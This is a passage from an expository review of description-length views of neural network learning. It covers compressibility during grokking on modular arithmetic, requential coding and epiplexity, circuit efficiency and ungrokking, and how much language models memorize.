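The same theory gives another kind of crossover. Suppose one solution has λ = 50, while another has λ = 100 but saves 0.01 bits per example. The simpler solution has the shorter total until 0.01n exceeds 50 log₂ n, at about 82,000 examples. After that the more complex one does, as the table of functions did when tasks repeated. Here, however, the length of the model increases slowly with n, because with more data it is worth stating the weights more precisely.

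### The local learning coefficient and the Pythia test

A network can have many good settings of its weights, and the regions around them can have different shapes. The local learning coefficient describes the region around one setting, such as the weights at the end of training. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2025) introduced a way to estimate it for large networks. The procedure makes random changes to the trained weights, favouring those that keep the loss low and stay close to the starting point. The estimate is the average loss after these changes minus the original loss, multiplied by a factor that depends on the sampling settings. For a simple bowl in d dimensions, the result is d/2, and any direction in which the loss is flat adds nothing.

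Urdshals and colleagues tested whether these estimates predict how far a network can be compressed. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. For checkpoints saved during training, they rounded the weights to a grid and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, an increase of 0.5 is large, because it lowers the typical probability of the correct next word by about 40%. Other limits on the increase gave similar curves.

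Checkpoints with higher estimated coefficients needed finer grids. Straight lines fitted this relation over a selected range of checkpoints with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fits left out some plotted points, and the study excluded checkpoints after step 90,000 because training appeared unstable.

In most of the models, the estimated coefficient and the number of grid values needed both rise during training. Later checkpoints of these language models are therefore harder to compress by rounding, which means training does not always make a network simpler. Anything else that rises steadily during training would also correlate with compressibility, and plotting the number of grid values against the training step instead of the coefficient gives similar curves. So the high R² values don't show that the coefficient predicts compressibility any better than training time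 does.

The theory also implies that the number of bits per weight rises linearly with the coefficient, but the straight lines fit the number of grid values, whose logarithm is the number of bits. Over a narrow range, both relations can look straight. A more serious problem is that the estimates are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. Taken literally, the formula would then give the largest model less than a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas even a grid with two values takes one bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues consider the estimates unrealistic for large networks and use them only to compare checkpoints of one model under the same settings.

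Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, checkpoints with higher coefficients were mostly harder to compress, but the relation levelled off late in the largest model's training. Removing attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, gave curves too irregular to compare.

### Separating structure from noise

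A short code for the data doesn't by itself show how much a network has learned, because part of the code describes unpredictable details. Finzi and colleagues separate what can be learned from these details by limiting the computation available to the observer. They choose the program that gives the shortest expected two-part code, among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. The length of this program is the *epiplexity* of the data. The expected length of the second part, which encodes the data using the program's probabilities, is the data's time-bounded entropy. Random labels count entirely as entropy, because storing them in the program would not shorten the total code, and the definition breaks ties in favour of the shorter program.

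The time limit matters for data that are simple but hard to predict. A cryptographic random number generator can be a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity. An observer with limited time who doesn't know the seed cannot predict the output, so for that observer the output is almost all entropy, with hardly any structure to learn.

Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of zeros and ones that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates, using one of three equally short rules. With rule 15, they learned to do this quickly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30, they made no progress, and almost all the information was entropy. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

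A further experiment with rule 54 produced a switch to a simpler solution. With more computation, models that predicted the final row directly appeared to learn more of the moving patterns that the rule creates, and their epiplexity rose. Above a certain amount of computation, models that could write out the intermediate rows gave the shortest total code, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these models had learned to apply the rule step by step. The simpler solution needed more computation, not more data. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation usually uncovers more structure.

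Measuring epiplexity requires a code for the model that leaves out the noise in its training data. Requential coding provides one, whereas the area under the prequential loss curve gives only a rough estimate. In requential coding, the sender trains a teacher network on the real data, and the receiver trains a student network on artificial examples drawn from the teacher. Any examples will do as long as they follow the teacher's probabilities, so the sender can encode them in roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions, plus a small overhead. If the data are fair coin tosses, both networks predict 50% heads, and the tosses take almost no bits. A prequential code uses one bit for each toss, and the estimate relies on subtracting these bits at the end.

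Researchers need only the length, so they can skip the encoding and sample directly from the teacher. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports that the procedure takes about twice the memory and 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training when teacher and student have the same architecture. Finzi and colleagues report that it is typically 2 to 10 times slower than prequential estimation. The prequential estimates were usually several times larger than the requential ones, though the two methods mostly ranked data sets in a similar order.

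Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare web text, chess games and CIFAR-5M, a large collection of small images. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, and over 99% of their information was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Web text had the most epiplexity, but it was still a tiny fraction of the text's total information.

### What each code counts as the model

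The codes differ in what sender and receiver share beforehand and in what they count as part of the model.

| Code | Shared beforehand | Counted as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy weights | architecture, prior, learning algorithm | the weights, each at its own precision |
| Prequential | architecture, training algorithm, seed | the extra bits needed while the network was still learning |
| Singular two-part | architecture, a grid of possible models | a region of weights with nearly the same predictions |
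| Requential | architecture, training algorithm, seed | the artificial examples that train the student |

The length of a prequential or requential code depends on how the network learned, while the other two codes describe its final weights. Two valid codes can therefore rank the same networks differently. Suppose networks A and B both compute modular addition perfectly and have 1,000 weights each. A needed 1,000 examples to learn the rule and B needed 3,000, and neither improved on new pairs before then. A looks simpler because its prequential code takes 6,820 bits, compared with 20,460 for B. But if A's weights need 8 bits each and B's need only 4, the ranking reverses when the weights are coded, with 8,000 bits for A and 4,000 for B.

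There is no contradiction, since every complete code gives only an upper bound on the shortest description. The best bounds here are 6,820 bits for A and 4,000 for B, but a better code for A could still reverse the order. The choice of code also matters for grokking, because the prequential length includes the bits used before the network learned the rule, however simple the final weights are. To show that the network itself becomes simpler when it groks, researchers need to encode its current weights in the same way before and after the jump, for example with the rounding and low-rank approximation that DeMoss and colleagues used.

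## Does a network become more compressible when it groks?

Small transformers that learn modular arithmetic usually become more compressible when they grok. Their weights get harder to compress while they memorize the training examples, then easier to compress around the time they grok, as we would expect if a rule replaces a stored table. However, the compressed networks probably still take many more bits to store than the labels they predict, and forcing weight matrices to be simple from the start has not made networks grok sooner.

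### Compressing a network without changing its loss

The main measurements come from a 2024 study by DeMoss and colleagues, published in revised form in *Physica D* in November 2025. They adapted a 2014 method by Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, who blurred each state of a simulation of two mixing liquids, compressed the result with ordinary software and took the file size as the state's complexity. The blurring removed random detail, but its strength was arbitrary. DeMoss and colleagues instead blur a network's weights and use the training loss to determine how much blurring is acceptable.

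The procedure starts with low-rank approximation. Any weight matrix is a sum of terms, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row, with a strength called its singular value. The rank of the matrix is the number of terms it needs. Dropping enough of the weakest terms leaves an approximation that takes fewer numbers to describe. For example, the feed-forward part of these transformers has matrices of 512 × 128 = 65,536 weights. An approximation with ten terms takes 10 × (512 + 128) = 6,400 numbers, plus the ten strengths. With more than 102 terms, the columns and rows contain more numbers than the original matrix, so the method keeps the original.

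The researchers then round the remaining numbers to a grid. They run the simplified network on the training data and accept it only if the loss has changed by less than a tolerance ε. An automatic search tries many combinations of the share of singular values to keep and the grid spacing. It compresses every accepted version with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and the size of the smallest file is the measured complexity.

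A limit on the change in loss is a better tolerance than a limit on the distance between the old and new weights. Suppose a network has 100,000 leftover weights of size 0.01 that do nothing. Setting them all to zero moves the network a distance of 3.2 in weight space and changes no predictions, while moving one important weight by 1 might ruin many. The loss changes only when predictions change, so using it as the tolerance lets compression discard details that don't affect them, much as JPEG discards details that people don't see. The loss is also a code length, so the damage from blurring the weights is in the same units as the bits saved.

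### The rise and fall of complexity

DeMoss and colleagues applied this procedure to transformers trained on the four arithmetic operations modulo 113. The networks had one layer for addition and multiplication and two for subtraction and division. The main plots average over six random seeds and use ε = 1.

In all four tasks, complexity rose as the regularized networks memorized the training set, then fell as they generalized. Without regularization, the networks also became more complex as they memorized, but they never generalized, and their complexity tended to stay high.

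The regularized networks in these plots were trained with two regularizers besides weight decay. The first was random noise added to the weights during training, which prevents the network from relying on very fine detail in them. The second was a penalty on the *spectral entropy* of each weight matrix, which is the entropy of its singular values when they are divided by their sum and treated as probabilities. Raising 2 to this entropy in bits gives the effective rank. A matrix with k equal singular values has effective rank k, while one whose normalized singular values are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits and an effective rank of 3.4. The penalty therefore favours matrices with a few dominant singular values.

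Networks trained with this penalty had a shorter total description length than those trained with weight decay alone. Some of this difference is expected, because the penalty rewards low effective rank, which the compression method exploits. The penalty also makes the main plots weaker evidence about ordinary training, which doesn't penalize rank directly.

The researchers added the penalty because they doubt that weight decay alone ensures a short code. In their simplified model, a positive weight takes

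log₂(range/precision) bits,

where the range is the largest value the weight can have and the precision is the smallest difference that matters. A weight between 0 and 1 with a precision of 1/16 takes 4 bits. If weight decay shrinks the range to 1/4 but the network comes to depend on differences of 1/1024, the weight takes 8 bits, although it is smaller. DeMoss and colleagues report that this kind of fine detail did survive weight decay in their experiments. Scale can mislead in the other direction too. Their summary of the work compares a network whose weights are all 10 with one whose weights are all 1. The first has a much larger norm, but both are very simple. Weight decay thus corresponds to shorter codes only when the precision stays fixed, as it does in the code with a bell-shaped prior and a uniform grid.

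### How much depends on the method

Without the blurring, compressing the raw weights with bzip2 gave files more than ten times as large. Their size stayed nearly constant throughout training, apart from small dips around step 1,000, when the regularized networks generalized. Rounding without low-rank approximation gave bounds about twice as large as the full method. These bounds still rose and fell in the networks with the spectral penalty, but not in the networks trained on addition and subtraction with only weight decay. A flat curve can therefore mean that the compressor is too weak to detect a change.

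A tolerance of ε = 1 is also generous. A network that has memorized its training set has a loss near zero. Raising the loss to 1 nat lowers the typical probability of a correct answer from nearly 1 to 0.37. For the 2,554 training labels in the addition task, this increase can lengthen the second part of the message by as much as 3,700 bits, about a fifth of the length of the raw labels. The revised version of the study includes tests at several tolerances. Larger tolerances gave smaller files, as expected, but file size still rose and then fell during training.

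As with the singular two-part code, the best tolerance minimizes the total message length. For fully trained networks, DeMoss and colleagues fitted the compressed size with a straight line in log ε, which matches the form of that code. If each halving of the tolerance adds A bits and the simplified network uses the whole tolerance, the best ε for n labels is A/n. With 2,554 labels, ε = 1 would be best if A were 2,554 bits. The plots of complexity over time use the same ε for every checkpoint, so they compare checkpoints fairly but don't show the shortest message at each one.

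### Is the whole message shorter than the labels?

In the 2024 version, DeMoss and colleagues say a model has compressed its data only if the two-part message is shorter than the raw labels, which take 17,400 bits in the addition task.

The study plots the compressed sizes without listing them, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. The attention and feed-forward matrices of the addition network take 6.3 million bits to store, and bzip2 barely shortens them. The full method compresses 30 to 40 times better than bzip2, which gives roughly 157,000 to 210,000 bits. That is 9 to 12 times as many bits as the training labels need, and about twice as many as the whole addition table needs. The ratio may vary between checkpoints, and the estimate omits the weights that represent the input and output symbols. These uncertainties are small compared with the gap, because the method would have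 to shrink the matrices about 360-fold to match the labels.

On this estimate, the plain list of labels is the shortest available message both before and after grokking. A network could lose half its complexity at the transition and still take far more bits to describe than the list. The fall is evidence that the network has become simpler, since the same method measured it before and after, but it doesn't show that the rule has become a shorter message than the list. The researchers did not try to find the tightest possible code, and a compressed size is only an upper bound, so a much better code for the same weights might be shorter than the list.

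Their generalization bounds are a related test. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the complexity of the network and n the number of training examples. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. All the bounds that DeMoss and colleagues obtained were vacuous, though the spectral penalty brought them closest to being informative. They attribute this to the large size of the networks and the small amount of data.

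With 2,554 examples, the square root is below 1 only if K is below about 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes. A rule of 10,000 bits would save 7,400 bits on the labels but give a value of 1.4. The bound is therefore stricter than the MDL test, and a network can pass the test even when its bound is vacuous. The sizes estimated above would give values between 5.5 and 6.4.

### Counting linear mappings

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) argued in *Grokking as Compression* that networks simplify when they grok. Their measure estimates how many different linear functions a network uses across its inputs, and doesn't involve compressing the weights.

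Networks with the common ReLU activation are piecewise linear, so one can measure their complexity by counting the pieces. The *linear mapping number* extends this count to smooth activations. For each pair of inputs, the researchers record the network's outputs at 21 points along the straight line between them. They use r² to measure how well a straight line fits each output, then average the results. A value of 1 means that one linear function covers both inputs.

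These values form a table with one row and one column per input. The linear mapping number is 2^S, where S is the entropy, in bits, of the table's eigenvalues scaled to add up to 1. If the inputs fall into c groups of equal size, with perfect linearity within each group and none between groups, this number is c.

The researchers trained three-layer networks with weight decay on addition modulo 31, the composition of permutations of four objects, and bitwise XOR of two five-digit binary numbers. XOR outputs a 1 wherever the two digits differ. Each network saw 80% of the possible inputs. On all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorization and generalization, and its relation to the test loss in this period was close to a straight line. The sum of squared weights had a more complicated relation to the test loss. The networks were nearly linear at the start of training,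 so their linear mapping number was low and rose before it fell, as complexity did in the later compression experiments.

For addition and permutations, the number levelled off after grokking. For XOR, it fell to 15, rose to 20, and then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network moved between two ways of handling the digits. It can treat (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) as four separate cases, which makes 20 for five digits, or treat (0,1) and (1,0) as the same case, which makes 15. These totals match the turning points, but the researchers did not look inside the network to check the explanation. If they are right, a network can become more complex for a while after it has generalized, because a longer version of the rule works slightly better.

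The linear mapping number depends on the layer it is measured from, and only the first hidden layer showed the gradual change before grokking. It is also not a complete code. The researchers interpret it as information by multiplying it by the size of one linear mapping. In the addition task, a mapping from the 100 hidden units to the 31 outputs has 3,100 coefficients. Even at 2 bits per coefficient, one mapping would take 6,200 bits, more than the 3,800 bits needed for the 769 training labels. The linear mapping number can therefore indicate whether a network is getting simpler, but it doesn't show that the network compresses its labels.

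### Other estimates of weight complexity

More recent studies have looked for the same pattern with estimates based on small blocks of weights. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) round each weight to a fixed number of binary digits, usually eight. They put the first digits of all the weights in one grid, the second digits in another, and so on, then cut each grid into 4 × 4 blocks. A precomputed table gives the complexity of each possible block, based on how often small programs print it. The estimate is the sum of the distinct blocks' complexities, plus a small amount for repeats.

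In a grokking experiment on arithmetic modulo 97, the network fitted its training data within a few epochs, and its validation loss reached zero after about 1,000. Estimated complexity stayed high until the validation loss had fallen, then kept dropping. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the estimate rose when a network began to overfit. The size of the raw weights after compression with gzip, another standard compressor, did not track learning in the Fashion-MNIST tests, which agrees with the flat bzip2 curves in the grokking experiments.

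Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also found that the estimated complexity of the language model Pythia-1B fell during training, whereas Urdshals and colleagues had found that most Pythia models became harder to compress by rounding. Both results can be true, because the rounding method measures how precise the weights must be, while the other method looks for repeated patterns at a precision fixed in advance. But they support opposite conclusions about whether training made the model simpler.

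In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar block method to a 48-layer transformer, far larger than the usual networks in grokking experiments. They sorted each layer's weights by size into four equal groups, so that shrinking all the weights uniformly would not affect the result. Complexity stayed high during memorization, fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as the network began to generalize, and was lowest at step 100,000. By then, bypassing the attention heads in the middle layers barely affected accuracy.

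Neither block method gives the length of a message from which a receiver could rebuild the weights, because the sum records which blocks occur and how often, but not where they go. Zhang and colleagues also don't require the network to work after they reduce its weights to four values, whereas DeMoss and colleagues check the loss of every simplified network. The block estimates support the claim that regular patterns appear in the weights around the time of grokking, but they can't be compared with the length of the raw labels.

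### A free-energy model of the switch

Zhang and colleagues also built a simplified learner to explain the fall in complexity. It has a p × p matrix whose entries link each frequency in the first input to each frequency in the second. Training minimizes what they call a free energy,

½ × (sum of squared errors) + β ln n × (number of nonzero entries),

where n is the number of examples and β sets the strength of the penalty. After each update, the learner deletes every entry below a threshold. A memorizing solution uses up to p² entries, or 9,409 for p = 97. The rule for addition needs only the p entries that link matching frequencies, or 97.

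This learner shows delayed generalization together with a sharp fall in complexity. But its objective explicitly penalizes nonzero entries, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradient descent also penalizes complexity. The researchers describe the sharp change as a property of the objective they designed, and they call the link to transformers a hypothesis that is "not a proof about SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks).

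Their formulas for the crossover also contradict their argument if r, the small error that remains while the rule is imperfect, is held fixed. They give the memorizing solution a free energy of βp² ln n and the rule a free energy of rn + βp ln n. They argue that memorization has the lower free energy when n is small and the rule has the lower when n is large. For a fixed r, the formulas give the reverse, because rn grows faster than ln n. With β = 1, r = 0.1 and p = 97, the free energy at n = 1,000 is about 770 for the rule and 65,000 for memorization. At n = 10 million, it is about 1 million for the rule and 152,000 for memorization. The two are equal near n = 1.3 million. The threshold for deleting entries, √(2β ln n / n), also falls as n grows, although the text describes it as rising.

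The researchers call the remaining error transient. If r does shrink to zero during training, the network eventually switches to the rule, but it does so because it gets better at applying the rule, not because n grows.

### Does compression cause grokking?

A fall in complexity at the moment of grokking has more than one possible explanation. Pressure towards simpler weights could force the network to learn the rule. The network could also learn the rule for other reasons, after which weight decay would remove the stored answers that are no longer needed. The revised study by DeMoss and colleagues favours the first explanation and suggests that a transition in complexity is "the central mechanism driving the grokking phenomenon". Their experiments don't separate the two, because the networks they compared differed in regularization as well as complexity. Those that grokked had weight decay,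 and those that stayed complex had no regularization at all.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested the order in which memorization, generalization and compression occur, and then intervened. They trained one-layer transformers with weight decay on addition modulo 97, using 30 random seeds, and tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices. One network never generalized. The other 29 memorized the training set within 250 steps but reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the feed-forward input matrix fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, however late that was. This is evidence against memorization triggering compression, because the rank should then have fallen at about the same step in every network.

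Networks that memorized but never generalized served as controls. Their effective rank fell by 15% to 23%, compared with about 60% in the networks that grokked. Both figures exclude the first 4,000 steps, when weight decay erases the random initial weights and lowers the effective rank whether or not the network will grok. Without controls, a researcher could easily mistake this early fall for the start of generalization.

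Rank usually began to fall before test accuracy reached 95%, but in 28 of the 29 networks it did so only after accuracy had passed 10%. Two further measurements suggest why. One tests how well the network predicts using only the frequencies that belong to the rule, and this improved about 2,000 steps before the 95% mark. The other removes those frequencies and tests how well the rest of the network predicts. Performance on this second test collapsed about 1,000 steps later, as the number of directions that the outputs depended on shrank. So the rule formed while the memorized answers were still present, and the network became simpler as it lost them. This supports the second story, at least for rank.

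For the intervention, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of a matrix from the start by writing it as a product of two smaller matrices. This changes training even when it doesn't limit rank, so they also ran a control with a full-rank product. The results below are for the feed-forward input matrix, whose solution needs about 13 directions.

| Form of the matrix | Runs that grokked | Average step at which they did |
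|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Product, full rank (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Product, rank at most 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Product, rank at most 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Product, rank at most 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Product, rank at most 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

Rank limits above 13 leave enough room for the rule, but none of them lowered the average time to grokking. Similar limits on the matrix that represents the input symbols stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. With five runs per setting and differences of several thousand steps between runs, a modest speed-up could have gone unnoticed. The limits might also make the rule harder to find, even though the finished rule fits within them. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that low rank alone is enough to cause grokking.

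These results don't rule out a role for description length, because rank and code length are different quantities. A low-rank matrix can contain very precise numbers that take many bits, while a matrix of cosines at every frequency has high rank but a short formula. Mehendale and Chopra's second type of network, with a single hidden layer, is close to the cosine case. It spread its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies, and its effective rank stayed near its maximum until thousands of steps after it had generalized. How far the rank then fell depended on the optimizer settings. Such a network groks without any drop in rank, but a code that describes cosines by their formula might still give it a shorter description after grokking than before.

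The delay between generalization and compression also varies across experiments. It averaged about 6,400 steps in the single-layer network, and *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports a delay of about 20,000 steps for rank compression. A measurement taken as soon as a network groks may therefore miss most of the compression.

Grokked networks are not necessarily the most compressible. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 113 and varied the size of the initial weights. Large initial weights led to grokking, while small ones let training and test accuracy rise together. Both kinds of network learned the same periodic features. The researchers compared their compressibility by deleting the smallest weights and measuring how much they could delete before the networks lost accuracy.

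Some of the steadily trained networks were far more compressible than the grokked ones. One trained with stronger weight decay could lose 95% of its weights with a 5% drop in accuracy, although its periodic features had begun to break down. This advantage depended on the training settings and disappeared with larger batches. Across the networks, compressibility did not correlate with test loss or with the local learning coefficient. In the runs that grokked, compressibility peaked just after the jump in test accuracy and then declined, whereas the block estimate of Bakhtiarifard and colleagues continued to improve. Two networks can therefore use the same rule and predict equally well but store the rule in very different numbers of weights.

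## Does the switch come at a predictable amount of data?

Adding training data favours the rule over the lookup table, as the code-length argument implies, but the task alone does not determine how much data networks need to switch. For addition modulo 113, experiments with very similar networks give values from about 800 training pairs to more than 2,500, depending on the starting weights and the length of training. The amount of data a network can memorize is a separate limit and can be more than 25 times higher.

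### The argument from growing complexity

In an appendix to their study of modular addition, Nanda and colleagues argue that memorization gets more complex as the training set grows, while the complexity of the general solution stays constant, so at some amount of data the general solution must become the simpler one. They present this as speculation. If training favours simple solutions, a network with little data should memorize, and one with a lot of data should generalize from the start. Grokking would occur in between, where the general solution is only slightly simpler and memorization is quicker to learn.

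The argument has to compare the two solutions at the same training loss. A network trained with weight decay can always reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights and accepting a slightly higher loss, so a table with small weights and low-confidence predictions could count as simpler than a rule with large weights and high-confidence predictions. Nanda and colleagues therefore claim only that the rule has smaller weights when the training loss is equal. In a two-part code, equal loss means the second part of the message has the same length for both solutions, so only the length of the model differs.

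Their experiments mostly agree with the argument. With modulus 113, networks trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalized immediately. Those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalized after 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). With modulus 53, networks trained on 30% of the pairs (about 840) never generalized at the usual weight decay but did at five times that strength. With modulus 401, networks trained on 30% of the pairs (about 48,000) generalized immediately.

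The results from smaller training sets for modulus 401 are harder to explain. Networks trained on 10% of the pairs, about 16,100, memorized them and never generalized, although the modulus 113 networks needed only 3,800 pairs. A larger modulus lengthens the rule. If the rule places each number on five circles, using 10 coordinates at 9 bits each, it takes about 36,100 bits for modulus 401. But memorizing the 16,100 labels takes 139,000 bits, so by this estimate the rule was already much shorter. Either the rule takes far more bits in a real network, or training failed to find the shorter solution.

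### Efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed the argument into a theory with testable predictions. They use the word *circuit* for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, and they assume that a network can contain a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one at the same time. Both contribute to the logits, which are the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Training minimizes

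cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²,

where the parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of weight decay.

Even when every training answer is correct, larger logits reduce the loss by making the answers more confident. But larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The *efficiency* of a circuit is how large its logits are for a given parameter norm. A more efficient circuit can achieve the same loss with a smaller penalty, so training should strengthen it and weaken a less efficient one.

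Grokking then requires a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this by simulating two ready-made circuits whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. When the generalizing circuit had half the norm of the memorizing one and grew more slowly, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it had twice the norm, the generalizing circuit never grew. When it was more efficient and grew just as fast, test loss fell without a delay.

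Suppose a network trains on D examples and then gets one more. A circuit needs more norm to fit the new example only if it doesn't already predict it. A rule predicts all new examples, so its efficiency doesn't depend on D, whereas a memorizing circuit gets less efficient with almost every example. For a handful of examples, memorizing should be more efficient. The *critical dataset size* is the amount of data at which the two are equally efficient.

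Suppose, as an invented example, that at a fixed logit size the rule has a squared norm of 600 and a memorizing circuit has 0.6 for each stored answer. The critical dataset size is then 600/0.6 = 1,000 examples. This is the same calculation as dividing a rule's length by 6.82 bits, with squared norm in place of bits.

Making weight decay ten times stronger multiplies both penalties by ten and leaves the critical size at 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore predict that the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. But stronger weight decay also makes training settle on smaller logits, so the prediction holds only if this shrinks the two squared norms by the same proportion.

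### Returning to memorization, and generalizing halfway

Varma and colleagues first measured efficiency in networks that contained only one kind of circuit. Networks trained on random labels could only memorize, and their norm at a fixed logit rose with the number of examples. In networks trained on large data sets, where the rule supplied more than 95% of the output, this norm stayed flat as the data set grew. Both results match the theory, though efficiency varied widely across random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

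The theory also implies that a network should abandon a rule it has already learned if it continues training on too little data. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalized perfectly, then continued on subsets of various sizes. On small enough subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The transition was sharp and came at the same subset size at every strength of weight decay they tried. They found the same result on most of nine further tasks.

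This is strong evidence that the relative complexity of the two solutions matters. The subset contained no new examples, and the rule already fitted every pair in it, so fitting the data did not require the network to change its answers. Slow learning of the rule cannot explain the change either, because the network had already learned it.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. The theory allows training to end with either circuit or with a mixture, which would give middling test accuracy. To look for mixtures, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 data set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six generalized late and only partially, which they call *semi-grokking*. One of their examples reached a test accuracy of 83%.

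Many other runs stayed at moderate accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. One run, with 1,532 pairs, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and 100% after 18 million, when its parameter norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect the network had found a more efficient version of the rule. A network that has not generalized after 40,000 epochs may therefore still have enough data to do so.

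The results for modulus 113 are not consistent with a single critical size.

| Experiment | Training pairs | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 3,831 | random | groks after about 10,000 epochs |
| Nanda and colleagues | 2,554 | random | no generalization after 40,000 epochs |
| DeMoss and colleagues | 2,554 | random, with additional regularizers | groks |
| Varma and colleagues | about 2,000 | random | one run at about 70% test accuracy |
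| Varma and colleagues | 1,532 | random | one run groks fully after 18 million epochs |
| Varma and colleagues | 800–1,000 | already grokked | about 70% test accuracy |

Networks trained from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs for the same partial accuracy, while networks that had already grokked needed only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. On small data sets, networks that had already grokked also ended with a lower training loss than those started from random weights. The ungrokking experiments are therefore probably a better measure of how efficient the rule is relative to memorizing, since results from random weights also depend on whether the network can find the rule.

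*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) offers a different explanation of semi-grokking and ungrokking. In its mathematical model, the training data determine which solutions are local optima, and with some data, both a memorizing and a generalizing solution can be local optima. That would also explain why the starting weights matter, since a network that starts near one optimum may never reach the other.

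### When does parameter norm stand in for bits?

Under the code that matches weight decay, a weight w takes

w²/(2σ² ln 2) bits plus a constant,

where σ is the standard deviation of the code's bell-shaped prior. The constant is the same for every weight, so for two networks with the same architecture, the one with the smaller norm has the shorter code. Under this code, the critical dataset size is a crossover in description length.

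If the table takes 6.82 bits per answer, a balance at 800 to 1,000 labels implies that the rule takes 5,500 to 6,800 bits. This is somewhat less than the 10,170 bits estimated earlier for the coordinates on five circles, but far less than the 157,000 bits or more that the compression method of DeMoss and colleagues appears to need for a similar network. At that length, the rule would never be shorter than the table. Either a much shorter code for these networks exists, or the balance in norm comes at a different amount of data than the balance in bits.

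The two could differ because the norm doesn't measure the precision of the weights or any patterns in them. A list of 1,000 weights that are randomly 1 or −1 takes 1,000 bits, while 1,000 weights that are all 1 take only a few, and both lists have the same norm. The rule's coordinates follow a cosine formula, so a code that used the formula would shorten the rule more than the table. The crossover in bits would then come with less data than the crossover in norm.

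The choice of penalty also matters. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which corresponds to a different prior, none of the networks grokked. They suggest that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the circular rule requires it to be spread out. Some networks did grok with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

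### How much can a network memorize?

A network might also stop memorizing because it has reached its capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of language models in *How much do language models memorize?*, using a definition of memorization based on compression. A model M has memorized a text x to the extent that the shortest description of x gets shorter when M is available. The amount memorized is K(x) − K(x | M), where K is Kolmogorov complexity.

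This amount includes generalization, since a model that can do arithmetic also shortens the description of a sum it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore introduce a reference model R, which represents general knowledge of the kind of data, and count only the bits that M saves beyond it:

K(x | R) − K(x | M, R).

They call this *unintended memorization*. In practice, they replace K with code lengths computed from the models' probabilities. When both models are available, the code uses whichever gives the text the higher probability. For example, if R encodes a sentence in 100 bits and M in 70, then M has memorized 30 bits of it. If M needs 120 bits, it has memorized zero bits.

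To measure capacity, they trained small transformers on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalize. Each sequence had 64 symbols drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the data set grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off, and they took the maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorized at most about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is enough for about 35,700 sequences.

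The average over all models was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the stored precision added only 9% to the capacity, which also suggests that file size is a poor measure of the information in the weights. These values are lower bounds, since models might store more with a better training method.

Once random data exceed the capacity, the total amount memorized stays about the same, so the model memorizes less of each sequence. With real text, the models also began to generalize. Their loss on new text rose as the training set approached capacity and fell rapidly once the set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to share information between texts.

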